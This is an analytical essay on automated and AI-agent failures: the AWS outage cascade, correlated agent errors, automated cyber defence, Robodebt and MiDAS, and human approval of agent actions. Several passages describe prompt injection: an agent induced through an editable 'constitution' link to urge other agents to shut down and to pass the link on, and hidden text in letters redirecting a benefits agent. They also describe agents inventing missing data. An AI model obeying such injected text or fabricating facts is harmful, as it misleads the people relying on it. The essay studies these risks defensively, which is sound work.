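DynamoDB was working again within three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers uses DynamoDB to renew a kind of lease with each server every few minutes, so leases ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually got the software working again by slowing incoming work and restarting some machines.

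A backlog of network settings then left new virtual machines without working connections. A health checker marked them as failed and took them out of service, restored them when the next check succeeded, then removed them again. The extra work slowed the checker, which triggered an automatic safeguard that removed more capacity, some of it healthy. Connection errors eased only after engineers turned the safeguard off at 9:36 a.m. Outside Amazon, the outage crippled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

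A smaller failure that night is especially relevant to agents. The AWS support site moved to another region as planned. Its designers had set it to bypass the account-data system if that system gave no valid response, but the system returned wrong data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. A program can easily recognise a missing response, but a language model that lacks the facts often produces a plausible answer instead, so the program that receives it has no obvious reason to switch to a backup.

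AWS is adding a "velocity control" that limits how much capacity one load balancer (a program that spreads traffic across machines) can remove when health checks fail. This would limit the damage when a health check is wrong, though it would not make the checks more accurate.

### Cascading failures and shared faults

A cascading failure is a failure in one component that causes others to fail in turn. The AWS outage was a cascading failure. The empty directory entry stopped DynamoDB, which let the leases expire, and the failures spread from there to the health checker.

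Many copies can also fail in the same way without affecting each other, because they share a fault. After the mistaken repair, all eight of Knight's servers had Power Peg on them, and each ran it when the flag arrived. The eighth server didn't pass anything on to the other seven.

Agents often share the same model. Suppose a thousand companies use procurement agents built on one model, and a new invoice format causes these agents to pay the deposit twice. All thousand agents may make the mistake on the same morning, although none has ever communicated with another. Cutting the connections between agents can stop a cascade, but it would not help here. The companies would have to change the model or its instructions, or stop the payments.

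Whether agents make independent mistakes matters for any plan to have them check each other. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using redundant agents to validate each other's outputs and requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes. Suppose each of three agents misses 5% of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same bad payment with probability 0.05³, or one time in 8,000. If they share a model and always miss the same payments, the probability is one in 20, and the second and third agents add cost without catching any more bad payments.

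Real agents probably fall in between. Different instructions or data may lead copies of one model to different answers, while models from different companies may share mistakes because they learned from much of the same text. An organisation could measure the overlap in their mistakes by giving all three agents the same set of known bad payments. It shouldn't infer the one in 8,000 figure from the agents' individual error rates alone.

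Some failures start in a shared dependency and then spread from one company to the next. If a model provider's service goes down, every agent that uses it stops at once. The companies that rely on those agents may then fail one after another as orders go unanswered.

### The planning, retrieval and execution agents

The six agencies describe a hypothetical cascading failure among agents that work closely together. A planning agent divides the work, a retrieval agent finds information, and an execution agent acts through tools. The agents delegate tasks and pick tools on their own, without strong checks.

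The agencies' cascade starts with a small flaw in how the agents coordinate, which makes them plan the same work repeatedly and pass each other vague tasks. Suppose a supplier asks about "the current contract" and the company has two on file. The retrieval agent reports that the request is unclear, and the flaw turns every unclear request into two new ones. After ten rounds, one question has become 1,024 tasks. Capping the steps each agent may take on a task might not help, because the count restarts with every handover. At this point the extra messages have slowed the system down, but only its availability has suffered.

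Some lookups in the slow system then fail. An agent that should have received the payment terms makes them up, and the next agent accepts them because they came from another agent in the system, so the data's integrity is now damaged too. An agent then selects a malicious or badly configured tool from another company. The agencies note elsewhere that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The tool's output contains harmful instructions, which take over one agent. Other agents trust its messages, so false information spreads, and the attacker gains access to confidential documents.

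The agencies conclude that the system's interconnected structure caused the failure, not any single bug. That seems right, but a single measure could still have stopped the failure from spreading. A cap on the total number of tasks per question would have prevented the overload. A program that marked missing terms as missing would have given the execution agent no basis for making things up, and a fixed list of approved tools would have kept out the malicious one. The agencies recommend several such measures, including rate limits, separate zones for high-risk agents, and a way to return the system to a known good version.

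The agencies give no probabilities, and a chain of failures can sound more likely than it is. If four further steps had to follow the first flaw, and each independently had a 10% chance, one flaw in 10,000 would lead to the whole cascade. That figure would understate the risk, because overload makes invented answers more likely and the search for a substitute tool makes a bad choice more likely.

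### Attacks that pass between agents

Wang and colleagues warn that a vulnerability in one OpenClaw agent may spread to other agents and services. The two-week experiment by Shapira and colleagues provides a small example. Someone persuaded an agent they didn't own to keep in its memory a link to a "constitution" for the group, an online document that person could still edit. Instructions later added to the document led the agent to try to get other agents to shut down. The agent also shared the link with a second agent without being asked.

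The attacker had prepared only one agent, which offered the same opening to another. This single case shows that such spread can happen, but not how often.

Whether an attack keeps spreading depends on how many new agents each compromised agent takes over. If it sends the hostile text to *m* others and each has probability *q* of being taken in and passing it on, the average is

*R* = *m* × *q*.

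The attack tends to grow when this number is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. The AutoRedClaw results suggested that about 9% of machine-written attacks on a weak model would succeed all the way from planting to the harmful act. If *q* were 9%, a compromised agent would need to reach about 12 others for the attack to grow. If *q* were 0.1%, the rate Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1, it would need to reach more than 1,000.

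These thresholds are rough, since neither test measured spreading. They are more useful for showing why fast cleanup matters. *m* counts every agent that a compromised agent writes to before someone cleans it up, so one that stays compromised for a month can write to a great many. *q* also tends to be higher when agents run on the same model, because they share its weaknesses.

### The case for automated defence

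Attackers have begun to use agents of their own. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model carry out the stages of a break-in. Their developers meant them for testing a client's defences with permission. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Compared with people working without such tools, the frameworks are faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run.

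American agencies report much the same. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) cites numerous incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), published on 5 December, lists signs that an agent is at work: very quick decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of passwords or keys it has just found.

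The damage formula also applies to intruders. An attacker's agent that takes one action a second can take 900 actions in the 15 minutes an analyst needs to read the alert and disconnect the machine, but only ten if software disconnects it after ten seconds. The FBI therefore wants the main containment steps, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, to run automatically, with staff reviewing them afterwards.

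The British government has a more ambitious plan, called Cyber Shield, to defend government networks and critical national infrastructure at machine speed. GCHQ, the intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs, has drawn up the blueprint. According to Computer Weekly, "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against them, without necessarily needing a person to intervene.

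The attackers' speed alone doesn't show that defenders need agents. According to Martin, the NCSC found that the frameworks exploit no new weaknesses and are noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. It considers nearly everything it has seen preventable by good security practice. A company that removes a forgotten key before an attacker's agent finds it doesn't have to respond at the agent's speed. But no large organisation finds every forgotten key, and 15 minutes is a long time to leave one exposed.

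### A thousand wrong blocks

Suppose a company's network produces a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 100 of them belong to attacks. An automatic defender flags 99% of the attack events and 0.1% of the harmless ones, and blocks everything it flags.

It correctly blocks 99 attacks. It also blocks 0.1% of the other 999,900 events, which is about 1,000. So only 99 of some 1,099 blocks, or 9%, are right. In general, if a share *b* of events are attacks, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are right is

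*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The result is poor because attacks are so rare. Better detection hardly helps, since a perfect detection rate would catch just one more attack. For even half the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. A second check can also help. If it confirmed 99% of the real attacks and only 5% of the false alarms, about 98 correct blocks and 50 wrong ones would remain. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, so another copy of the same model might be a bad choice.

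During a large attack, a much higher share of the same defender's blocks are correct. If 10,000 of the million events are hostile, it makes 9,900 correct blocks and about 990 wrong ones, so 91% are correct. An organisation could reasonably let software act more freely during such an attack than on an ordinary day, provided it could reliably tell the two apart.

It can be difficult to tell an attack from a technical fault. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) mentions widespread outages that had affected Microsoft platforms and federal agencies a few weeks earlier. Officials attributed most of them to technical faults, though the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident. A defender that treated every outage as an attack would have isolated systems that were already disrupted.

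Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the NCSC, makes a related argument in its *One does not simply defend agentically*. As Martin (2026) summarises it in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, an attacker's agent gets a clear signal of whether a break-in worked, while a defender often can't tell whether an action prevented anything. An attacker also loses little when an attempt fails, whereas a defender acts on the systems he is trying to protect, so a patch can take down the remote-access service or a new firewall rule can stop the company from doing business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that organisations can't yet rely on defence by agents.

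The calculation supports his caution, but it leaves out how much harm a wrong block causes. With 1,000 wrong blocks for 99 right ones, automatic blocking is worthwhile if a right block prevents more than about ten times the harm that a wrong one causes. If a wrong block makes an employee spend two minutes logging in again, the day's 1,000 errors take up about 33 hours of staff time. Most companies would gladly accept that to stop 99 intrusions. But if a wrong block disconnects a hospital's drug-ordering system, even one error may be unacceptable.

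### Limited and reversible responses

Under the NCSC's framework, as Martin reports it, the risk of automating a defensive action depends on the action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Some common responses differ quite clearly on these criteria.

| Automatic response | Reach | Cost if wrong | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a user to log in again | One person | A short delay | Nothing to undo |
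| Revoke an agent's token | One agent | Its work stops | Issue a new token |
| Block an internet address for ten minutes | Everyone behind that address | Some customers can't connect | The block expires |
| Isolate the payment server | The whole company | No payments go out | Reconnect it and check interrupted payments |
| Patch every computer at once | The whole company | Perhaps no working computers | Possibly a visit to each machine |

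The responses at the top are good candidates for automation, unlike those at the bottom. An expiry time, as in the ten-minute block, can make an uncertain action safer. The FBI warns organisations to vet the internet addresses on its own list before blocking them, because cloud companies reassign addresses. An address that an attacker used in October may now belong to a harmless business, which a permanent block would shut out.

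Limiting how many actions a defender can take in a given time also helps. For example, it might isolate up to five machines an hour on its own but need a person's approval for the sixth. Amazon's velocity control works on this principle. The drawback is that an attacker who has taken over 50 machines keeps most of them until someone approves further isolation.

Attackers can also turn automatic defences against their owner. A rule that locks an account after ten failed passwords lets anyone lock out the finance director by typing ten wrong passwords for her account. If software isolates any server that shows signs of an attack, an intruder can fake those signs on a server he wants to shut down. Keeping automatic responses narrow and temporary limits what an attacker gains by triggering them.

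An action may also be reversible in principle but not in practice. An engineer can undo a firewall rule only if the rule hasn't cut off her access. During the AWS outage, engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could proceed with the recovery. A sensible test is to rehearse the reversal while the affected system is down.

The FBI also advises that any internal system that reads untrusted material from outside should be unable to change records or system settings without a person's approval. This is hard to reconcile with its call for automatic containment, because an automated defense has to read what attackers send. The FBI mentions attack programs that identify themselves to websites with friendly words such as "authorized" and "security-scan". A language model that reads the log might classify these programs as legitimate. Worse, an attacker could put a prompt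 injection in the same place.

The two recommendations are compatible if a simple program handles containment. It could revoke any token that is used from two countries within a minute, without reading any of the attacker's text. Meanwhile, a language model could study the logs and advise the analysts. This arrangement would provide most of the speed the FBI wants and avoid much of the risk that worries Chismon, but it would miss subtle attacks that no fixed rule describes.

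### Telecoms networks and operational technology

In a telecoms network, an agent might reroute traffic around a broken cable, restart equipment, or switch off some mobile masts at night to save electricity. These jobs are attractive to automate because they involve frequent small decisions. But if one agent, or many copies of one model, controls 10,000 masts, a single wrong assumption about when traffic is low can leave a large area without service. People there would be unable to call an ambulance, and some would be unable to report the fault.

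Failures can also spread from mast to mast. When an agent switches off a mast, phones connect to its neighbours. If those become overloaded and another agent mistakes their slow response for a fault and restarts them, their phones move to the next masts. Amazon's health checker removed working machines in much the same way. A limit on how many neighbouring masts can be off at once would help if it applied to all the agents combined. Engineers would also need a way to reach the equipment without using the network they are repairing.

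Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as power grids, water plants and factories. Automatic action in these settings predates AI agents. Protective devices on a power line disconnect it within a fraction of a second when they detect a fault, because no person could do it in time. Engineers know beforehand what such a device will do, as they do with the rule that locks accounts.

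Many of the usual remedies work less well with physical equipment. A backup can restore a deleted file, but it can't repair a burst pipe or recall water that has already left the plant. Isolating a suspicious computer is often the safest response in an office, but isolating the controller of a running pump may be more dangerous than leaving an intruder connected for another ten minutes. Plants also can't always install patches promptly, because that may mean stopping production.

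The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer readers to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) for advice on governing AI in these settings. CISA and its partners set out four principles: understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. They strongly advise against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology.

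A water plant could send copies of its sensor readings to an agent that has no connection back to the pumps. The agent might notice that a filter is clogging and recommend a change in the chlorine dose. An operator would decide whether to make the change, and a separate device would refuse any dose outside a fixed range set by engineers, whoever requested it. The agent could still do harm by giving bad advice, especially if the operator had come to trust it, but it couldn't act on 1,800 wrong readings in 15 minutes.

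This gives up some of the benefit, because the plant reacts no faster than its operator, and at night there may be only one operator. A plant could let the agent make small adjustments itself if the fixed limits also restrict how quickly the dose can change. Water in a large tank mixes slowly, so an operator might have an hour to catch a gradual error. Grid operators don't have that time, because supply and demand have to match from moment to moment.

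The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out direct control of a pump or a power line. Yet they also observe in their guidance that such systems increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, including in support of essential functions. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a news item from November 2026, predicts in its headline that AI-powered attacks will hit British critical infrastructure within two years. CISA already counts critical infrastructure organisations among American victims, though an attacker who breaks into a utility's computers still has much to do before they can stop its pumps. Operators may therefore feel pressure to automate their defences where a wrong block would do the most harm.

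## Automated decisions in public bodies

A benefits office can also make a thousand mistakes, such as refusing payments or claiming false debts, before anyone notices, and the people affected can't go elsewhere for benefits. Public bodies automated such decisions long before language models could use tools. Two of their systems, one in Australia and one in Michigan, failed badly enough to lead to official reviews and years of litigation.

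### What counts as an automated decision

Automated decision-making means reaching a decision about a person or system without a human judging the individual case. The best-known law on it, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, covers only decisions about people. GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces the article, which gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally need the last of these grounds. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including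 profiling* gives the right to obtain human intervention as an example of a safeguard. According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but the UK has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D.

The word "solely" causes most of the difficulty. Suppose an official confirms 400 computer recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. The official took part in each decision but probably didn't judge each case individually. The effect of a decision can also be hard to classify. An automatic request for a payslip matters little unless the program stops the claimant's payments when she doesn't answer.

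Australian usage is broader. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* defines the term to include any computer system that automates all or part of an administrative decision, even if the system only recommends an outcome or guides an official through the facts and the law. The same software could therefore count as automated decision-making in Australia but fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

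An automated system can advise on a decision, make it, or also carry it out. A system that advises shows an official that a claimant's declared income doesn't match her tax record, and suggests a review. If the system makes the decision, it sends her a notice that she owes $2,000. If it also carries out the decision, it takes the $2,000 from her next tax refund. By then, an appeal can only get the money back.

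Automatic debt collection can also continue after officials have agreed to pause it. A Senate report reproduced by the law blog barnoldlaw (2022) describes an Australian disability pensioner with a brain injury whose debt a tribunal was reviewing. The benefits agency had noted on her record that recovery should pause, yet she kept getting calls demanding repayment. Staff first suggested that the calls were a scam, but later explained that a computer was making them and that nobody could override it.

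### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, but the scheme took the income employers reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and averaged it across the fortnights.

As a simplified example of the error, suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 in a fortnight. A student earns A$800 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. For the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and claims the full benefit, as she is entitled to. Her tax record shows A$10,400 for the year, an average of A$400 a fortnight. The system calculates that she was overpaid 0.5 × (400 − 150) = A$125 in each of the 13 fortnights and raises a debt of A$1,625. It could then add a 10% "recovery fee". Averaging creates no false debt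 for someone who earns the same wage all year, so the false debts fell mainly on people with casual or seasonal work.

For years, the benefits department had compared tax and benefit records only to pick out about 20,000 files a year for staff to examine. Under the scheme, staff no longer asked employers for details, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Recipients had to disprove the figure online, for periods up to five years back, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have expected the system to apply averaging to most of the rest. From September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notices a week, and by late January 2017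 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the judge said the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected with these debts, and the latest settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

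The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, it refunded what it had collected through averaging, paid A$112 million under a first settlement and agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million under a second, which the court approved in June 2026. Services Australia expects the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

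### Why appeals didn't stop it

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many who did succeeded. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, against about 114 that accepted it. But the first tier didn't publish its decisions, and the department corrected the debts that people successfully challenged but kept using averaging for everyone else. It never appealed to the second tier, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against one such appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

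Even 431 decisions are only about one per thousand people affected. Most recipients had little to base an appeal on, because the debt notices didn't show how the department had calculated the amount.

Other checks also failed. In-house lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's debts were accurate based on the available information. Outside solicitors drafted an opinion in August 2018 that averaging wasn't permissible, but the department never had it finalised. When a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a ruling. A second case, Amato, led to a court declaration against averaging in November 2019.

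Kyrou, a judge, describes the reforms that followed. The replacement tribunal must publish decisions that contain significant legal conclusions, can compel a department to attend, and must report systemic problems to ministers. These measures closely fit the problems in Robodebt, because a published ruling against income averaging would have applied to every debt calculated that way.

### MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the whole process could run without staff. The program flagged a discrepancy in the records, generated a questionnaire, decided whether the claimant had committed fraud, and then intercepted tax refunds or garnished wages.

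The program sent the questionnaires to claimants' online accounts. Because it also searched claims from the previous six years, some went to people who had stopped drawing benefits long before and so no longer checked those accounts. Claimants had ten days to reply. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), failing to return the form led to a finding of fraud, as did certain multiple-choice answers. The program thus treated a missing reply as evidence of intent, although the most likely explanation was often that the claimant had not read the message.

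MiDAS also made an averaging error similar to Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them across every week of the quarter, so someone who worked only in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have had a job in both months. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), this practice accounted for 72% of the reversals among 14,454 cases in which staff had some part. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

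The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published its completed review of fraud determinations in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017). The review covered 49,910 people, some with more than one case.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

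The often-quoted error rate of 93% in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) comes from an earlier review of only some cases. The agency argued that in most reversals people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. If so, the program often identified overpayments correctly but wrongly accused people of fraud, and it was the accusation that carried the penalty. The reversal rate was lower where an investigator took part, but 44% is still a poor result for a process that included a person. The difference suggests that staff caught some errors, though the agency may have referred different kinds of cases to them.

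*Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022) shows that a timely appeal did not always stop the agency from taking money a person did not owe. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman he owed $19,910 in benefits and penalties. He protested on time through its website. The agency passed the protest to the state's hearing system, which sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency seized his tax refund. It did not look at what he had submitted until September, when it concluded that he had been eligible all along and canceled the finding. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, before the review dealt with the rest.

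The court held in 2022 that claimants could sue the state for damages. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement. WXYZ's *3,000 Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that 3,206 people qualified.

Robodebt did arithmetic, and MiDAS followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of if-then rules. Neither used a language model. A faulty rule makes the same error in every case that meets its conditions, which is how the harm became so large. Because Robodebt's error was consistent, the Australian government could find the debts that relied on averaging and refund them once it accepted that averaging was unlawful.

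### One claim, handled by an agent

Suppose a warehouse worker claims unemployment benefit after her job ends. She qualifies if the company dismissed her, but not if she resigned. She uploads her payslips, and the company sends a letter about her departure. The benefits office's AI agent reads the documents, looks up her tax and address records, decides the claim, writes the reasons and starts any payment.

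The first danger is the company's letter, which could contain hidden text saying that the office has already confirmed a resignation. The agent might act on it, as with any prompt injection, whereas MiDAS couldn't have followed a sentence in a letter. The claimant would be the victim and would probably never see the letter. A claimant could also hide text in a payslip to get her claim approved. A benefits office can't tell its agent to ignore mail from strangers, as a family can, because it has a duty to read it. If the office receives 20,000 claims a week and 1% contain hostile text, it faces 200 attempts a week. At the 0.1% success rate that Anthropic reported for one of its models, the office would wrongly decide about one claim every five weeks. At the 2.9% reported for GPT-6 Sol, it would wrongly decide about six a week.

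The agent's lookups are the next danger. Robodebt compared fixed fields in two sets of records, whereas an agent with access to several databases chooses what to open. Hidden text might make it a confused deputy by leading it to fetch the new address of a claimant's former wife and include it in a reply. Even without an attacker, the agent might come across a health record while checking the warehouse worker's address and infer that she left because she was ill. Administrative law requires officials to consider relevant evidence and disregard irrelevant matters, as UNSW Allens Hub (2023) notes in a submission on automated government. An office can enforce this by keeping the health database out of the agent's reach, but the requirement is much harder to enforce once the record is in the model's context.

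The Parliament of Australia lists greater consistency among the benefits of automated decisions. A fixed rule provides it, even when the rule is wrong, but a language model may not. If two colleagues lose their jobs on the same day, and one letter says the company "let her go" while the other says "she left us in March", the agent may approve one claim and refuse the other, with plausible reasons each time. An office could test for this by running the same file 20 times, then changing only the wording of the letter or the claimant's name. If the answer changes, at least one of the answers is wrong.

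This variation also undermines the remedy that eventually ended Robodebt. A tribunal that finds the refusal wrong has ruled only on how the agent read one letter. There may be no shared rule to strike down, so the office can find the other people it wronged only by deciding their claims again. An agent that keeps notes between tasks, however, can create a shared rule that no official wrote or approved. A note that staff from this warehouse usually resign, for example, would be applied to every later claim from there.

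Claimants' own agents could also overload an office with claims. An agent seeking money its owner may be entitled to could file for every possible benefit, reapply after each refusal and appeal automatically. Suppose an office can decide 4,000 claims a day and receives 3,800. If agents raise the number received by 16%, to 4,400, the backlog grows by 400 a day and reaches 8,000 after 20 working days. The office then has a strong reason to let its own agent decide claims without human review.

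I wouldn't call all of this harmful, and a government shouldn't either.

Some of the extra claims would come from people who were entitled to the money but had never applied. Appeals that were easy to file might also have helped against Robodebt, since 100,000 pending cases are harder for a department to ignore than 431 unpublished rulings.

### OpenClaw in Chinese state offices

An employee of a public body can also install an agent without any official decision to automate. This happened widely enough in China that the authorities intervened in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the central government warned state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers.

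Some of the Chinese notices restricting OpenClaw were not outright bans. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* cites unnamed people familiar with the notices, who said the terms varied. Some notices extended the restriction to personal phones on company networks, while others only required approval before use. Several agencies had to report existing installations so that security staff could check and perhaps remove them. The recipients included the country's largest banks. Two government bodies did not respond to the reporters.

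The accompanying guidelines from the national vulnerability database advise people who continue to use the software to run the latest official version, grant minimum permissions and limit exposure to the internet. They prohibit deploying with administrator accounts, using skill packs that require passwords, and switching off the audit log. In April the country's computer emergency team followed with an advisory on secure deployment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment* (2026).

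Meanwhile, local governments were promoting the same tool. Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for applications built on OpenClaw. The two policies are compatible, since a city may want companies to develop agents without wanting one to read the city's files.

China's curbs were about leaks and intrusions, and the reports don't mention agents deciding claims. But security and decision-making can be hard to separate. If a caseworker has OpenClaw summarise claim files on her office computer, it is advising on decisions, and the claimants have no way of knowing. A court can at least find out what a formal system such as MiDAS did, because it has a name, a budget and a start date. While China's notices restrict agents, Britain plans to use them in Cyber Shield, though they would act on computers and not on benefit claims.

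### Accuracy without reasons

Some would accept an agent whose decisions nobody can explain if it makes fewer mistakes than officials do. Suppose caseworkers wrongly decide 10% of claims and an agent wrongly decides 5%. Over 100,000 claims, the agent would make 5,000 fewer wrong decisions, and most of the people affected would presumably prefer the right decision to a well-explained wrong one. The reasons caseworkers write down also aren't always their real ones.

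Part of the reply is that reasons help people to correct mistakes. If a share *e* of decisions is wrong and appeals correct a share *c* of those, the share that stays wrong is

*e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose caseworkers give reasons and get 10% of decisions wrong, while an agent gives none and gets 5% wrong. If claimants who get reasons manage to correct 60% of mistakes and those who get none correct 10%, then 4% of the caseworkers' decisions stay wrong, compared with 4.5% of the agent's. This result depends on an optimistic correction rate. If the agent's error rate were 1%, claimants would have to correct 91% of the caseworkers' mistakes to leave as few wrong decisions, which no appeal system is likely to achieve. A large enough gain in accuracy therefore outweighs the loss of reasons, at least if all mistakes are equally bad.

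Average accuracy can also hide mistakes that fall mostly on one group. Suppose nine-tenths of claimants have steady wages and the rest have irregular wages. A system that is right for 99% of the first group and only half of the second is right 94.1% of the time overall. That is better than caseworkers who are right 90% of the time for both groups, but the system makes five times as many mistakes as they do on claimants with irregular wages. The office could find this by testing each group separately, provided it thought to test that group.

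The more serious difficulty is deciding what "accurate" means. Robodebt used an unlawful method, but the Ombudsman found in 2017 that the debts it raised were accurate on the available information. In a sense they were, because the program divided the income correctly. Lawyers and tribunal members could establish that the method was unlawful because they could find out what it was. If an agent gives no usable reasons, a high accuracy score might only mean that it agrees with past decisions, including the unlawful ones.

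The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that where government automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review and experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Publishing an agent's instructions and the name of its model would satisfy that wording, but would not let an expert predict any of its decisions. The commission also recommended a body with power to audit automated decisions. This suits agents better, because auditors can take a random sample of claims and decide them again by hand without knowing how the agent works. If Michigan had done this with 50 of the computer's fraud findings, it could have expected to overturn about 42, so it would probably not have needed a larger sample.

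An audit shows how often a system is wrong, but not whether the warehouse worker's refusal was a mistake. She needs a reason she can dispute, and UNSW Allens Hub lists giving reasons and placing the burden of proof on the decision-maker among the requirements of administrative law. A claimant whose application succeeds needs an explanation much less. An office could therefore let a well-tested agent approve straightforward claims, with audits to catch false approvals, and leave refusals, debts and accusations of fraud to an official who must give reasons.

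## Human approval, shutdown and responsibility

A human in the loop is a person who has to approve an action before it happens, such as an official who must sign each refusal of benefits. People can also watch an agent and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend all three.

### Before, during and after an action

Suppose the school agent is about to email the child's medical note to the wrong Mrs Brown. If the parent has to approve outgoing mail, she can stop it. Only approval can prevent the harm from a single action, and only if the request shows what is wrong. If the prompt just reads "Send email to Mrs Brown?", the parent can't tell which Mrs Brown will receive it.

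Supervision can't prevent an agent's first wrong action, but it can stop the ones that follow. If the school's own agent is sending wrong notes to 900 families, a secretary who notices after the third can stop the other 897. But someone has to be watching, and there is usually nobody to interrupt an agent that works at three in the morning. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents in real time, and noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched the agent's plan on one side of the screen and its actions on the other. Eight of them said they switched back and forth and often missed actions because the screen changed too fast.

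People who review an agent's actions afterwards can undo some harm and stop a mistake from recurring. A parent who finds on Sunday that the agent misfiled three emails can move them back and correct its notes, but she can't return a form on time if it was due on Thursday.

Users tend to move from approving each action to supervising the agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that a legal duty to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. That may be right for programmers, who can run the code to see whether it works, but an email can't be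 tested this way because sending it already has consequences.

### Why reversibility matters

Human approval should depend more on whether an action can be undone than on how important it looks. A two-line message with a medical note attached may look routine, but it needs approval because the disclosure can't be undone once the recipient has read the note. There is less need for approval to move 10,000 emails to an archive, since one command moves them back.

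If the agent acts without approval and gets it wrong, the expected harm is

*v* × *u* + (1 − *v*) × *h*,

where *v* is the chance that a later review catches the mistake in time to undo it, *u* is the cost of undoing it, and *h* is the full harm. Suppose losing track of the archived mail would cost €500, but a review puts it right 95% of the time for €5. The expected harm is about €30. A wrong message that does €200 of harm, and that nobody can recall, costs the full €200. So the message needs approval more, although the archive has more at stake.

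Whether an action can be reversed depends on the circumstances as well as the type of action. An engineer can reverse a deletion if a separate backup exists. PocketOS learned the importance of separate backups from a damaging deletion. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They recommend that permission prompts show whether and how the user can roll back an action.

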